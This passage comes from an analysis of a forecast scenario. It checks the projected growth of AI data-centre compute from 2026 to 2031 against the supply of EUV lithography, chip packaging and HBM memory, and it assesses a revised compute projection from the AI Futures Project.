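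The scenario compares the stock in 2031 with output since 2026, but 30 GW already existed, so factories only have to add about 346 GW if owners retire no chips. That still slightly exceeds what half of the EUV capacity would allow. Under ASML's newer plans, which give chipmakers 670 machines by the end of 2029, the five-year ceiling is about 670 GW, and half of that is 335 GW. If the 2031 figure is for the end of the year instead, the scenario passes comfortably.

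### Why the EUV test isn't enough

Supply can cover the five-year total but still fall short in one of the middle years, so the next table splits the 346 GW by year and checks each input, using ASML's current plans and assuming every chip is a Rubin.

| Year | GW added | Share of EUV capacity needed | CoWoS needed / supply, million wafers | HBM needed / supply, billion GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 36 | 42% | 1.0–1.5 / 1.3 | 3.8 / 4.4 |
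| 2027 | 60 | 58% | 1.7–2.5 / 2.0 | 6.4 / 5.7 |
| 2028 | 83 | 65% | 2.3–3.4 / 2.6 | 8.8 / 7.4 |
| 2029 | 92 | 58% | 2.6–3.8 / 3.3 | 9.8 / 9.7 |
| 2030 | 75 | 39% | 2.1–3.1 / 4.3 | 8.0 / 12.6 |

The path is hardest to supply in 2027 and 2028, when it needs more HBM than the assumed supply and well over half of all EUV capacity. By 2030 it needs much less of everything than factories could make. Over the five years, HBM supply of 39.8 billion GB exceeds the 36.7 billion GB needed, so the total is plausible but the growth comes too early.

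Changing one coefficient would close the HBM gaps. If a Rubin takes 3.5 kilowatts of site power instead of 2.8, each gigawatt supports a fifth fewer packages, and memory supply is just sufficient every year. Designs that use less memory would have a similar effect. The EUV limit is harder to overcome if AI's share of EUV capacity reaches only about 30% by 2030, as Enverus expects.

If AI's share stayed at 30%, the machines would add about 200 GW in five years and the stock would reach 230 GW. If the share rose evenly from 30% in 2026 to 50% in 2030, the stock would reach about 310 GW at the start of 2031. The higher figure seems the better central estimate, since AI's share of N3 production is rising much faster than Enverus's forecast would suggest. It puts the world roughly ten months behind Europe 2031's path.

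Expected sales in 2026 fit this slightly slower path. Chipmakers will probably sell 22 to 29 million H100e, which would draw 25 to 32 GW if they were all B300s, a little less than the scenario's 36 GW.

Europe 2031 mentions that memory and packaging also limit production, and uses this to argue that real output will be well below the EUV ceiling. But assuming that half the capacity goes to AI doesn't test those inputs, and it makes the result depend almost entirely on a share that Europe 2031 doesn't derive from anything. Europe 2031 calls the bound "conservative", which would be fair only if AI's share were likely to average more than half from 2026 onwards.

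### The AI Futures Project's revised projection

Europe 2031 takes its slowdown from unpublished work by the AI Futures Project. The project's 2025 spreadsheet projected 435 GW worldwide by 2030. The May draft of Europe 2031 gives the project's revised figure as 300 GW and says it would appear in a coming scenario called AI 2030. The final version, from June 2026, omits that figure and says only that growth will be somewhat slower.

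AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* followed in July. In this scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction, so any growth in computing power in the scenario reflects government policy as well as manufacturing capacity. As of early October 2026, the project's blog listed no separate compute forecast. Until one appears, the 300 GW figure, which comes from another group's draft, deserves less weight than a published projection.

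If both figures refer to the same point in 2030, the revision from 435 GW to 300 GW is a 31% cut, which makes the projection more plausible. Starting from 30 GW at the beginning of 2026, reaching 435 GW by the end of 2030 would take 60% of the world's EUV capacity over five years, while reaching 300 GW would take 40%. If the figures are for the start of 2030, the shares rise to 85% and 56%. The old projection is then close to impossible, and even the new one would require more than half of EUV capacity to go to AI from 2026 on.
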